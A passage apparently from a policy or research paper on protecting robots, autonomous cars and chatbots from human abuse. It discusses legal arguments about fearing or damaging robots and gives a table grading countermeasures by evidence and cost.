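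A second objection is that, as Zhu and colleagues argue, courts may have to accept more mistaken fears because most people do not know how robots behave. This argument becomes less convincing as robots become common, because somebody who passes delivery robots every day would find it harder to claim that one was terrifying.

Nishiwaki and colleagues mention a proposal to ban violence against robots, along with the argument that such violence can upset bystanders and harm the character of the person who commits it. A ban could still allow self-defence, but the two conflict more when a robot is designed to frighten people. If a robot shouts and swings its arm to scare off a child, a nearby adult could reasonably fear harm and therefore have a legal justification for breaking it.

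### Which measures have evidence behind them

The grades in the table reflect the best public test of each measure's effect. "Tested on AI" includes laboratory tests and applies whether or not the result was good. "Untested" means no operator or researcher appears to have published a test, though a company may have run one privately.

| Group | Measure | Grade | Evidence and main cost to others |
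|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Pausing service near unrest | Untested | Waymo has done it without a comparison; passengers lose rides |
| Effort | Locks | Tested only elsewhere | Cut theft of protected cars; may shift theft to unprotected ones |
| Effort | Detecting blocked cameras | Tested on AI | 97% accurate on artificial obstructions; false alarms could delay traffic |
| Effort | Repairing pictures automatically | Tested on AI | Made detection worse without a quality check; could hide real objects |
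| Effort | Rate limits | Untested | Common in industry; honest users may reach the limit |
| Risk | Cameras watched by staff | Tested only elsewhere | Reduced crime in public places; one success in San Mateo; loss of privacy |
| Risk | Accounts for chatbot users | Untested | Users have to identify themselves |
| Risk | Robots that move towards adults | Tested on AI | Less abuse in a shopping centre; deliveries would arrive late |
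| Risk | Alarms | Untested | Noise for neighbours |
| Risk | Prosecution | Tested only elsewhere | Court cases had no consistent effect on attack-for-hire services |
| Rewards | Rapid cleaning | Tested only elsewhere | Subway graffiti disappeared, but many things changed at once |
| Rewards | Robots that show anger | Tested on AI | 37% fewer obstructions in a laboratory; may frighten children |
| Rewards | Chatbots that cannot make binding offers | Untested | Less help with unusual requests |
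| Rewards | Human approval of refunds and offers | Untested | Customers wait longer |
| Provocations | Quieter depots | Untested | A judge found the noise reduction insufficient; nobody counted blockades |
| Provocations | Robots that avoid busy pavements | Untested | Slower deliveries |
| Excuses | Notices and rules for riders | Tested only elsewhere | Online warnings seemed to reduce attacks for hire; little cost |
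| Excuses | Laws that count lost service as damage | Untested | Could criminalise peaceful protest |
| Safety conflict | Letting a car drive away from attackers | Untested | Could injure innocent pedestrians |
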